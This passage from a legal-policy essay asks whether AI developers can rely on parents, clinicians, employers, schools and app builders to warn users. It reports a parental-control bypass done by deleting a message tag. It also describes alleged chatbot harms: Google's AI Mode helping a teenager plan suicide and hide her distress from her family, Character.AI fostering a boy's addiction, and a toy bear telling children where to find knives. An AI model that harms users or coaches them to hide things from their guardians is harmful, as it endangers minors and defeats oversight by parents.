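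Children can get around some controls without lying. Family Link's screen-time limits do not apply when a child uses an iPhone or a web browser, and the institute's testers bypassed ChatGPT's parent-set study hours by deleting a tag from the start of their messages. A teenager who gets around study hours may only be avoiding homework, but one who uses an unlinked account prevents the parent from receiving any alerts. In that case, the developer cannot plausibly say that it relied on a parent it could not contact.

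### How many alerts would be right

Serious crises are rare in any given week, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 1,500 of 1,000,000 linked teenagers are at acute risk in a particular week. The detector catches 90% of them, or 1,350, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985. If the company alerted parents to every flag, it would send 11,335 alerts, and only about 12% would be correct.

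If false alarms fell on linked families at random, about 41% of those families would receive at least one within a year. The same teenagers would probably set off the detector repeatedly, so fewer families would be affected, but they would each receive more false alarms and have the most reason to stop reading the alerts.

Human review can greatly improve these numbers. Suppose that reviewers dismiss 95% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. Parents would then receive about 1,714 alerts, of which 71% would be right. But the reviewers would have to read 11,335 conversations a week. At ten minutes each, that would take almost 1,900 hours, or nearly 50 full-time staff for every million linked teenagers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so its detector may flag far fewer than 1% of teenagers, or the number of linked teenagers may be low. If neither is true, reviewers must be taking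 a long time to reach some conversations.

The share of alerts that are correct doesn't account for teenagers without a linked parent. Suppose 10% of teenagers at acute risk have a linked parent, the detector catches 90% of those teenagers, and half of the alerted parents act in time. Alerts would then lead to timely help for 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 4.5% of teenagers at acute risk.

OpenAI and Meta give no figures for their alerts that could replace these inputs. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, two of four parents received an alert. Using that rate as a rough substitute for one of the inputs lowers the estimate from 4.5% to 2.5% if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But four accounts are far too few to rely on, and the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

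| Invented scenario | At-risk teenagers with a linked parent | Linked cases that lead to an alert | Alerted parents who act in time | At-risk teenagers helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Reviewers dismiss a tenth of the right flags | 10% | 81% | 50% | about 4% |
| Detection as in the four-account test | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The detector misses nobody | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
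| Half of at-risk teenagers are linked | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% |

On these assumptions, a developer would gain little from perfecting the detector and a great deal from linking more families. The linking rate among teenagers at risk could be lower than a company's overall uptake suggests, because parents who set up controls are probably closer to their children than average, and teenagers who expect trouble at home have the most reason to refuse an invitation.

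The estimate also leaves out any benefit alerts might have before an emergency. A parent who receives a false alarm may still discover that a child is unhappy, and some teenagers may use a chatbot more cautiously once they know a parent's account is linked to theirs. No company has published evidence that could be used to quantify either effect.

### What alerts cost teenagers

Privacy is the most common objection. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, told Meta that teenagers "have a right to privacy" but that parents need to know if a child may be at risk. Withholding the transcript is a sensible compromise, but it means the parent has to start a difficult conversation knowing little about what the teenager wrote. Topic lists reveal less about each conversation but cover many more of them. A teenager who has asked about sexuality or religion may not want a parent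 to see even the topic.

Better review spares parents from false alarms, but it still intrudes on teenagers' privacy because a stranger has to read each conversation. In the invented example, reviewers would read the conversations of 9,985 teenagers a week who were in no acute danger.

Teenagers also cannot be sure who will hold their messages later. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reported Character.AI's collapse in October 2026. According to Brinsa, a newly formed company has bid $10 million for a package that includes users' chats, on condition that a court allows the transfer of the chats without asking users again. A teenager who reads about the proposed sale has another reason not to confide in a chatbot that reports to anyone, although alerts did not cause the sale.

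Some teenagers are in danger from a parent, and an alert could expose them to punishment or reveal to an abusive parent that they have been looking for help. Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's description of the alerts explains what a reviewer should do if a conversation suggests that a parent is dangerous. The right to unlink from a parent's account protects these teenagers, but it also lets a teenager in crisis stop a loving parent from receiving alerts. OpenAI cannot prevent that simply by changing the setting without also removing the protection for teenagers whose parents are dangerous.

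A developer could let teenagers choose which adults receive alerts. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets adult users name somebody to be told about a serious suicide risk. If teenagers could name an aunt or a school counsellor alongside a parent, fewer would have to choose between an unsafe alert and no alert. This would complicate a developer's claim to have relied on the parent, but it would probably protect more children.

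Schenck suggests that alerts may silence the teenagers who most need help. A child who sees Google's planned notice may decide not to mention self-harm to Gemini, and the parent would know no more than before. Keeping the alerts secret would be worse, because teenagers would soon hear about them from friends and have good reason to feel betrayed. It is unknown how many would go quiet. Some would presumably talk to a person instead, which would be a gain, while others would turn to a chatbot without alerts or tell nobody.

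### Figures the companies could publish

OpenAI and Meta could settle much of this with records they probably already have. The most useful figure would be the share of teenagers flagged for a serious risk who had a linked parent at the time. It would replace the 10% in the calculation and show whether linked families are the ones that need alerts least.

For each alert, a company could also publish how long its software took to flag the message, how long the reviewer took, and when the parent opened the notification. Averages would hide the longest delays, which matter most, so the company should report the slowest tenth separately. Missed cases are harder to count because a company may never learn of them. It could start with deaths and hospital admissions that families report, and check whether its software had flagged anything beforehand. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged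 hundreds of their son's messages but that no one told the family, and if they are right, better detection alone would not have helped.

Parents could tell the company whether an alert was justified and what they did about it. Many won't reply, and those who do may not be typical, but partial answers would be better than assuming that half of parents act in time. Companies should also report how many teenagers unlink their accounts soon after an alert.

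Meta is in a good position to measure whether alerts discourage teenagers from mentioning self-harm. It introduced the alerts in four countries in July 2026 and planned to add the rest later in the year. Researchers could compare how often supervised teenagers mentioned self-harm to Meta AI in the two groups of countries, before and after July. If mentions fell only where the alerts had started, that would suggest teenagers were holding back, especially if mentions by unsupervised teenagers in the same countries did not fall.

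## Whether developers can rely on hospitals, employers and schools

If developers can reasonably rely on any intermediary under the Restatement test, it should be a deployer such as a hospital, employer or school. Unlike most parents, these deployers usually chose the AI system and can decide who uses it and who checks the results. They often employ people trained to notice danger. The law also holds them responsible for their patients, workers or pupils, which gives a developer some reason to expect that they will act on a warning.

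A particular deployer may lack some of these advantages. An overworked nurse may be trained to question a model's advice but have no time to do it. A school may supervise its pupils closely but be unable to see what a chatbot tells them, as a North Carolina family alleged in November 2026.

### Whether a clinician is like a prescriber

A court could fairly easily extend the drug rule to diagnostic models, because a physician who consults one can examine the patient and reject its advice, much as she can decide against prescribing a drug.

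The comparison is weaker on what the physician has to watch for. If a drug maker warns that a pill damages eyesight in a few patients, the physician knows which symptom to look for. A model's mistakes have no common sign, so the physician has to catch each one separately, often in a confident and well-written answer.

The doctor may also never see the software's mistake. If it ranks a patient with chest pain as low priority, the patient waits while the doctor who might have disagreed treats someone else.

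Congress made an assumption similar to the one behind the drug rule. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't review the warnings for exempt software as it reviews a drug's package insert, so patients depend more on clinicians actually checking the advice.

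### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right alone and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time if they saw no support for it in the sources the model cited, and only 35% of the time if they thought a source supported it.

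This complicates Yao's proposal that professional AI systems should show the source of each claim. Citations may well have helped when the model was right, since physicians who had initially been wrong adopted its answer 77% of the time with a supporting source and 34% of the time without one. But the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those already convinced by an answer may have been quicker to see support for it, so the study can't show how much of the difference the citations caused.

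Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust, so the exact figures may not apply in a clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The review adds that users defer to a system more when its answers are harder to check.

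*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that a developer would prefer to cite, in which AI assistance improved pathologists' diagnoses overall. Accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations, and the pathologists adopted a harmful error from the model in 0.2%. But these percentages include all the observations in which the model was right, so they don't show what share of the model's errors the pathologists adopted. That share would be one in ten if the model was wrong in 2% of observations, and half if it was wrong in 0.4%.

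Several trials also cast doubt on how much clinicians add to the AI's performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians working with AI outperformed those using conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The drug rule assumes that the doctor's judgement improves on what the manufacturer provides. A physician who is less accurate than the model at a task will struggle to catch its rare mistakes, although she may have information about the patient that the model lacks.

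These results bear on the legal reliance test, which covers what a supplier could have known. A developer can hardly argue that it expected clinicians to catch nearly every error when published experiments suggest they won't. It has a better case for expecting them to act on specific information about where the model fails.

Clinicians do not always receive such information. From January 2025, a federal rule required makers of certified health-record software to let users see how the predictive tools they supplied had been trained and tested, and which uses were out of scope. In December 2025, the health department proposed withdrawing most of that requirement. Clinicians may also need training as well as documents. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that clinicians benefit more from AI when they learn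 how to use it.

### Warnings to employers

California's leading case, *Webb*, did not decide whether a supplier can rely on an employer to warn its staff. Courts elsewhere often allow this reliance, as Massachusetts did for the solvent suppliers, but they look closely at what the employer knew.

In *Adams v. Union Carbide* (1984), a federal appeals court applying Ohio law ruled for Union Carbide, which had sold a hazardous chemical to General Motors. Union Carbide had told General Motors about the dangers and kept that information up to date, and General Motors had its own duty to keep the workplace safe. In 1985, another federal appeals court upheld a ruling for companies that had supplied sand to a Virginia foundry whose workers said they had developed silicosis. The foundry understood the hazard, the sand was delivered in bulk, and the foundry's workforce kept changing.

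In the same year, that court refused to let asbestos manufacturers rely on a Virginia shipyard to warn its workers, in *Oman v. Johns-Manville*. The danger was grave, and the manufacturers could have printed a warning on the packages at little cost. A developer whose product appears on each worker's screen can also warn workers directly, so in that respect it is closer to the asbestos manufacturers than to the sand suppliers.

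A supplier that knows more about a danger than the employer does may not be able to rely on the employer to protect workers. In *Gray v. Badger Mining* (2004), Minnesota's highest court let a foundry worker's claim against a sand supplier go to trial. There was evidence that the supplier knew disposable masks gave poor protection against silica dust, and that the foundry didn't. Similarly, an employer may know that chatbots make mistakes but not that the one it bought tends to leave out the step of switching off a machine before clearing a jam.

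Chemical manufacturers can more easily justify relying on employers because federal workplace rules require employers to keep safety data sheets and train their staff. No equivalent federal rule covers how employers train workers to use AI. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces safe, but in most states an injured employee can claim only workers' compensation from the employer, not damages for negligence. If the developer has discharged its duty by informing the employer, the worker gets nothing beyond those benefits.

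### *Emma v. Google*

The lawsuit against Google that most directly tests reliance on schools concerns a 13-year-old in Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app on the Chromebook it issued her, a laptop that runs Google's software, but not Google Search, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Search includes AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature that runs on Gemini.

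The family alleges that AI Mode first appeared during an ordinary search. Emma had no history of mental illness. She began using it heavily in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. It allegedly convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

On 17 March 2026, monitoring software from another company flagged a document titled "Funeral" in Emma's school account. She had started it on 13 February, according to the complaint as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). News reports said that the school then warned her parents. But the family's lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that the school's software was misconfigured and alerted a counsellor who had left nine months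 earlier, who then alerted the family. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged in to the school account and saw her daughter writing a suicide note. Emma's father intervened. Emma survived and now has weekly therapy, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

Google allegedly alerted no one. Emma's parents say they had not known that she could use its AI. They also allege that Google gives ordinary account holders full transcripts of their AI conversations but withholds those of students, so neither schools nor parents can read them. In a guide for schools, Google (2026) states that administrators can retrieve even temporary chats with the Gemini app, but Emma's school had blocked that app. For Search, Google tells administrators in the help page *History and Personalization in Search services for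 Workspace for Education users* that they can control students' history by turning off the whole service.

A Google spokesperson said the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again".

AFP and the New York Times reported that the family sued in a California state court on Monday, 2 November 2026, but the family's lawyers give the date as 4 November. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved to federal court on a Wednesday, presumably 4 November, which may explain the later date. The move was not a ruling on the merits. The judge may have to choose between California law and the law of North Carolina, which does not allow strict liability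 in product cases. That choice could determine whether the family's two strict liability claims, over the design and the warnings, survive. The other six claims include negligence, fraudulent concealment and a claim under California's companion chatbot law.

If Google argues that it relied on the school, it can point out that the school chose which tools to allow and used software to detect danger. That software eventually found the document. But Google would have to show that it had actually counted on the school to supervise conversations in AI Mode. The school's decision to block the Gemini app suggests that it did not want its pupils having such conversations at all. The school also could not have supervised the conversations if it was in fact unable to read them.

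If its safeguards could detect what Emma was writing, Google could also have notified the school's administrators directly, or put a message on her screen, without waiting for another company's software to flag a document. Google could not be expected to know that the school's alerts went to a former employee, but a developer that sends its own alerts can ask schools to confirm each term who should receive them.

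### What a school can control

Schools have a duty to supervise pupils, and those that receive certain federal internet subsidies must filter what pupils see online and monitor their activity. This gives developers some reason to rely on schools, although immunity rules often make public schools hard to sue. The duty is also of little use if the developer's product does not let the school intervene.

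The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reported in August 2026 that schools had no switch to turn off the AI features in Google Search while keeping Search itself, even though Google tells schools that they are in control. Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, which trains schools to use AI, said of blocking Search: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

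According to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), the Los Angeles school district disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year, and later disabled the AI summaries in search results. Google's position would be better if Emma's school could have done the same the previous winter and knew how, because the school would then have resembled a doctor who can decline to prescribe.

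On 3 November, Google announced that it would turn off Search and its AI tools for pupils until an administrator turned them on. But a school that wants Search must also accept AI features (ABC News, *Google will cut off search access for students at schools*, 2026). An administrator's decision to turn something on is better evidence of reliance than silence, but that evidence is weaker when the school can refuse the AI only by giving up Search.

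In August, Google switched on a Gemini tab in Google Classroom for many pupils. According to Education Week (2026), Google's view was that a blog post in June had given schools time to prepare. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* notes that the change affected only schools that had already allowed certain Gemini tools, but that several administrators learned of it only afterwards. Administrators have to find a blog post for themselves, so it is little better as a notice than the product cards that doctors in *Cornish* seldom read.

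Parents may object to the school speaking for them at all. In a separate privacy case in July 2025, Google argued that it did not need parents' consent to collect pupils' data because schools had consented, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). Even if Google is right, asking a school or a parent to consent to data collection does not warn them about safety risks.

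On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states filed a class action in Texas. They want a court to make Google remove Gemini from its educational products or let schools and parents decide whether pupils use AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). They are not asking for damages, so a victory might not establish what Google owes a pupil its AI has already harmed, but it could give schools more of the control that a reliance defence depends on them having.

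### Contracts between developers and deployers

A developer and a hospital can divide the work of keeping patients safe by contract. The developer may promise to provide documentation and report new faults, and the hospital may promise to train staff and keep a clinician in charge. The contract may also forbid certain uses. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from using its models to give tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

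Contracts often also include an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. If a patient wins $1 million from the developer and the hospital has agreed to indemnify it in full, the hospital ultimately pays. The indemnity doesn't change the patient's claim against the developer, so the developer still owes the money if the hospital goes bankrupt.

The patient never agreed to the contract between the developer and the hospital. Courts once let manufacturers avoid negligence claims from people who had not bought from them, but New York's highest court rejected that defence for dangerous products in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), and other states followed. Under section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, contractual disclaimers do not defeat otherwise valid product liability claims for personal injury.

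A contract can still help the developer in court as evidence of the actual reliance that *Webb* requires. A clause in which the hospital agrees to train every nurse on a particular failure is good evidence. A clause that makes the hospital responsible for "all clinical decisions" shows that the developer wanted the hospital to take the blame, but not that anyone understood the risk. Even a specific clause loses value if the developer learns that the hospital is ignoring it. A developer that runs the system on its own servers may be able to see this in the usage records.

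### Duties to inform deployers in Europe and Colorado

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires that deployers of high-risk systems receive instructions covering the system's purpose and accuracy, foreseeable risks to health and safety, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

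These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, education and emergency patient triage. For AI in products such as medical devices, they agreed to a delay until 2 August 2028. A general chatbot in a school's search engine might not count as high-risk.

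A 2024 Colorado law would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation about known risks and limitations. The legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires developers to document intended uses and known limitations for deployers. It covers decisions such as who gets a job or a place at a school, so it would do little about conversations like Emma's. Neither law lets injured people sue under it.

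Laws like these could make it more reasonable for developers to rely on deployers, by requiring deployers to act on what they are told. They also leave developers less excuse for not informing American hospitals, since a developer that already prepares detailed instructions for European hospitals could share them at almost no cost. But following these laws would not discharge a developer's duty to an injured person. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. It also prevents a company whose defective product injured someone from paying that person less because a hospital's mistake contributed to the harm.

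### A triage assistant in a clinic

In a hypothetical case, patients at an American clinic describe their symptoms on a tablet, and an AI assistant ranks how urgently each needs care. A nurse reviews the rankings when she has time. Over a year, 200 patients arrive with heart attacks, 50 of them women under 55. The developer's tests suggest that the assistant wrongly ranks 12% of these women as non-urgent, but only 2% of the other 150 patients. At those rates, it would miss six of the younger women and three of the other patients.

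Suppose first that the developer gives the clinic these figures and tells it to have a nurse immediately see every younger woman with chest pain, regardless of the assistant's output. The clinic agrees in writing and trains its nurses.

The first factor, the gravity of the risk, counts heavily against the developer because a delay can be fatal. The second, how likely the clinic is to act on the warning, favours the developer because the clinic has a duty to its patients and nurses can follow the instruction without noticing that a particular ranking is wrong. If nurses follow it for five of the six younger women, the number of missed heart attacks falls from nine to four. The third factor is the feasibility of warning patients directly. Someone in pain could do little with a table of error rates, but the tablet could tell patients to alert staff if they feel worse. The developer should include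 that message because it is easy to add, and doing so would give the developer a strong defence to a warning claim. A patient could still argue that a system with a 12% error rate for younger women was defectively designed.

If the developer instead sends only a notice saying that AI can make mistakes and clinicians should use their judgement, the danger is just as grave, but the clinic no longer knows which patients need extra attention. A nurse may see nothing odd in a low ranking for a 40-year-old woman, and the experiments on wrong advice suggest that the nurse would often accept it. The developer could have prevented this by sending figures it already had. It would probably lose on whether its reliance on the clinic was reasonable, even if a jury also blamed the clinic for giving the nurse too little time.

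A developer that had never compared its results by age and sex might not escape either, since the risk was knowable.

### What is still missing

An appeals court could answer the question *Webb* left open about employers. For hospitals, the most useful ruling would settle whether a developer can rely on the drug rule whenever a clinician uses its system, or must first prove that it gave the clinician specific information about errors. *Emma* could reveal what Google told her school, whether the school could have turned off AI Mode, and who could read her conversations, though the public may never learn this if the case settles before trial.

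Researchers could settle part of the dispute sooner with an experiment. They could randomly assign clinicians to receive either a detailed account of where a model fails or only a general disclaimer, then have both groups use the model on cases where its errors are known and about as common as in practice. They would then compare the share of the model's errors that each group catches. If the detailed account makes little difference, developers will have a much weaker case for relying on clinicians, however good their documentation is.

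## Whether developers can rely on app builders

A hospital or school passes on an AI system that another company made, whereas an app builder makes its own product and often shows users only its own name. If the teenager in the invented case had confided in such an app, the model's developer would have had no account for the teenager and no email address for the mother. It could have written only to the app builder, though it could still have trained the model to warn the teenager.

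The developer could argue that it reasonably relied on the app builder to warn users, and a court would then apply the factors from *Webb*. The developer would do better to argue, under the component parts rule, that it owed users no warning about the app because it supplied only a part. That rule does not require the developer to prove that it relied on anyone.

### A sound part in a dangerous product

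The rule comes from section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, which the California Supreme Court set out in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016). A part's supplier can be liable if the part was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. It can also be liable if the plaintiff proves that it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm. A supplier is not liable if its part was sound and it had no substantial role in the design. Otherwise, the Restatement explains, the supplier would have to employ people to check the decisions of a company already responsible for the finished product.

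*The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article that favours the rule, gives examples of substantial participation by a supplier: designing a part for a particular use in the finished product, helping to change the product so that the part fits, or choosing which part would suit it best. The article also describes a Texas case in which a garbage truck rolled over and injured its driver. The truck's manufacturer tried to recover its costs from the seat's maker. The claim failed because the manufacturer had designed the truck and chosen the seat itself, and nobody had shown that the seat was defective.

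A developer that sells the same model to thousands of app builders through a standard connection does none of these things, but a developer whose engineers help a toy company adapt the model for four-year-olds may do all three.

It is harder to say whether the model is a sound part. The component parts rule protects suppliers whose materials become dangerous only because of what the buyer does with them. In *Ramos*, a foundry worker alleged that fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster and sand had scarred his lungs. The California Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the suppliers use the rule, because their materials had allegedly injured him while he used them as the suppliers intended. The court distinguished *Webb*, in which the asbestos had gone into a finished pipe, but in that case too the supplier's own material had allegedly caused the injury.

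Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller of raw coffee beans that contain arsenic does not escape all liability just because another company roasts and packs them. By contrast, a maker of pig iron is much less likely to be liable when a distant buyer turns the iron into a child's tricycle and the iron proves unsuitable. A model that tends to deepen a user's despair in long conversations is like the beans, because it will bring that tendency to every app. A model that behaves well until an app builder instructs it to play a jealous lover is more like the iron.

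### Silicone for breast implants

California's best-known decision in favor of a component supplier is *Artiglio v. General Electric Co* (Benke, 1998). General Electric (GE) sold silicone compounds in bulk to McGhan, which made them into gel for breast implants. Women with McGhan's implants sued GE for failing to warn McGhan of dangers of silicone in the body that GE knew or should have known about. The court upheld the dismissal of their claims before trial, even though GE knew what McGhan was making.

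GE owed the women no duty because the material was not inherently dangerous, GE sold it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer changed it substantially, and GE had a limited role in designing the implants.

Benke thought the lack of inherent danger was perhaps the most important condition. Other manufacturers had safely used GE's silicone in many non-medical products. Language models likewise have many uses that endanger nobody, such as summarising contracts. But the supplier has to prove this condition, as the California Court of Appeal (2015) held in a case where a distributor of mineral spirits had not done so. A developer would need evidence of how its model behaves with users like the one who was hurt, and its own tests might show that the model is dangerous for them. The condition is also partly circular. Under *Webb*, any dangerous product sold without an adequate warning counts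 as defective, so a developer may have to show that it gave an adequate warning before it can use a rule that would excuse it from giving one.

Some app builders are sophisticated buyers, such as Character.AI, whose founders had built language models at Google. Others are small firms that know how to connect to a model but not how to test one. McGhan had a legal duty to investigate the hazards of its implants and was able to do so, but even an expert app builder can usually test only what the model writes.

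Benke contrasted McGhan with the buyers in an earlier case about plastic tubing. The manufacturer sold the tubing to hospitals in 100-foot rolls, knowing that heart surgeons soaked and stretched it to make catheters. One catheter kinked inside a patient, who needed surgery to remove it. The court let a jury hear her negligence claim against the manufacturer. The surgeons were less able than an implant company to test the material, and they had changed it much less.

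Most app builders also leave the underlying model unchanged and only add instructions, a name, a voice and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. Telling the model to be a friendly bear is probably not a substantial change. Fine-tuning, in which the app builder trains the model further on its own examples, could be one if it altered the behaviour that caused the harm.

GE met the last condition even though it regularly advised implant makers, because it had no control over how they designed, tested or labelled their products. A developer that answers app builders' technical questions should meet it too. But GE couldn't alter an implant after McGhan had sold it, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers supplies its component again with every reply and can change how the finished product behaves overnight.

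Benke's ruling covers suppliers that meet all four conditions. A developer might well meet them if a logistics company fine-tuned its model to sort delivery notes. If a companion app did little more than give the model a personality, the developer would probably fail the third condition and struggle to meet the first.

### The claim against Google in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. App stores then listed it as suitable for 12-year-olds. According to his mother's complaint, he talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, became addicted within a couple of months, and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and died by suicide moments after a last exchange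 with one of the chatbots. His parents and therapist had all tried to help, but they lacked the information they needed.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users might read too much meaning into the model's text. The founders left that November to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired the founders.

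On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). She had to take Garcia's allegations as true. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that its chatbots' words were protected speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the words were speech.

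Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products. But she followed a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not any idea in it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots wrote, but also about the app's design, including the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the chatbots' human mannerisms. Conway allowed the product claims as far as they arose from design defects like these.

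Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks this distinction is illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection applies more strongly to a bare model than to an app with a sign-up page that could check ages, because nearly everything a model does is produce text. A plaintiff suing only the model's developer would have to describe the fault as a general tendency of the model, such as posing as human, rather than as the particular sentences it wrote.

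Google denied that it had made or distributed Character.AI. It argued that Garcia had not alleged that the app contained any proprietary Google part, or that Google had substantially participated in putting one there. Conway agreed that Google had not supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, which should reassure researchers.

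But Garcia also claimed that Google had invented and first built the model underlying Character.AI, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. She said the app "wouldn't be a product" without the specialised chips that Google provided through its cloud service. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the component claim to proceed. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which Garcia said had led Sewell to take its words too seriously.

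This reasoning is weakest where it treats cloud computing as participation in the app's design. Renting out chips does not determine how a chatbot talks to a child. In *Artiglio*, Benke quoted a draft comment to section 5 under which technical services do not count as substantial participation if the supplier has no control over the product's design, testing or labelling. Conway herself cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with the car's manufacturer had still not substantially participated. Garcia would not have needed this step if she could have proved that Google supplied a model that was itself defective.

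Conway relied on an unusually close relationship between the two companies, so Goldman overstated the ruling in worrying that it could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for other companies' apps, and so lead developers to keep their models to themselves. But Conway's point about computing could apply to any developer that runs its model for app builders on its own servers.

Conway also let Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies go forward. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's internal research on LaMDA could support an inference that it knew, and Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. Goldman replies that either company might have dealt with the early concerns after 2021, a possibility Conway could not consider on a motion to dismiss. A developer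 could not answer this kind of claim by showing that it had warned the app builder, because the warning would tend to prove that the developer knew.

The claim for failure to warn survived because Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of monitoring his technology or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to do so. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, given that her son was the user. The ruling did not settle who should have received a warning.

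The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had examined evidence about what Google contributed, so nobody knows whether the component claim would have succeeded at trial. Such claims matter most when the app builder cannot pay. Opponents of section 5 fear that an injured person will have nobody to recover from if the product's maker is insolvent and the component's supplier is immune. *The Buck Stops Here* dismisses this concern because the same risk exists in most product cases. That is true, but it does not help a family with a strong claim against a company that has no money.

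### AI toys

The connection between Google's work and Character.AI was disputed. With several AI toys, there is less doubt about who supplied the model, and the products were clearly meant for children.

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four AI toys. The results also appear in NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025). The worst came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The bear told researchers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex at length. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. In NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the policies prohibit any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18, and that the company monitors and enforces them.

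FoloToy withdrew its toys but soon resumed sales. Futurism found that customers could again choose OpenAI models for Kumma, including the newly released GPT-5.1. OpenAI told PIRG the following March that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or may have opened an account under another name, and either would be reason to doubt OpenAI's ability to enforce its own ban.

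Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's testers, as new customers, for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

| Developer | Rule on children, as PIRG described it | Did it ask about children at sign-up? |
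|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No users under 13 in its own chatbot, but toy companies may use its models | No |
| Meta | No users under 13 in its own chatbot | No |
| xAI | No users under 13 in its own chatbot | No |
| Google | App builders may not use its models in products for minors | No |
| Anthropic | No users under 18 in its own chatbot | Yes |

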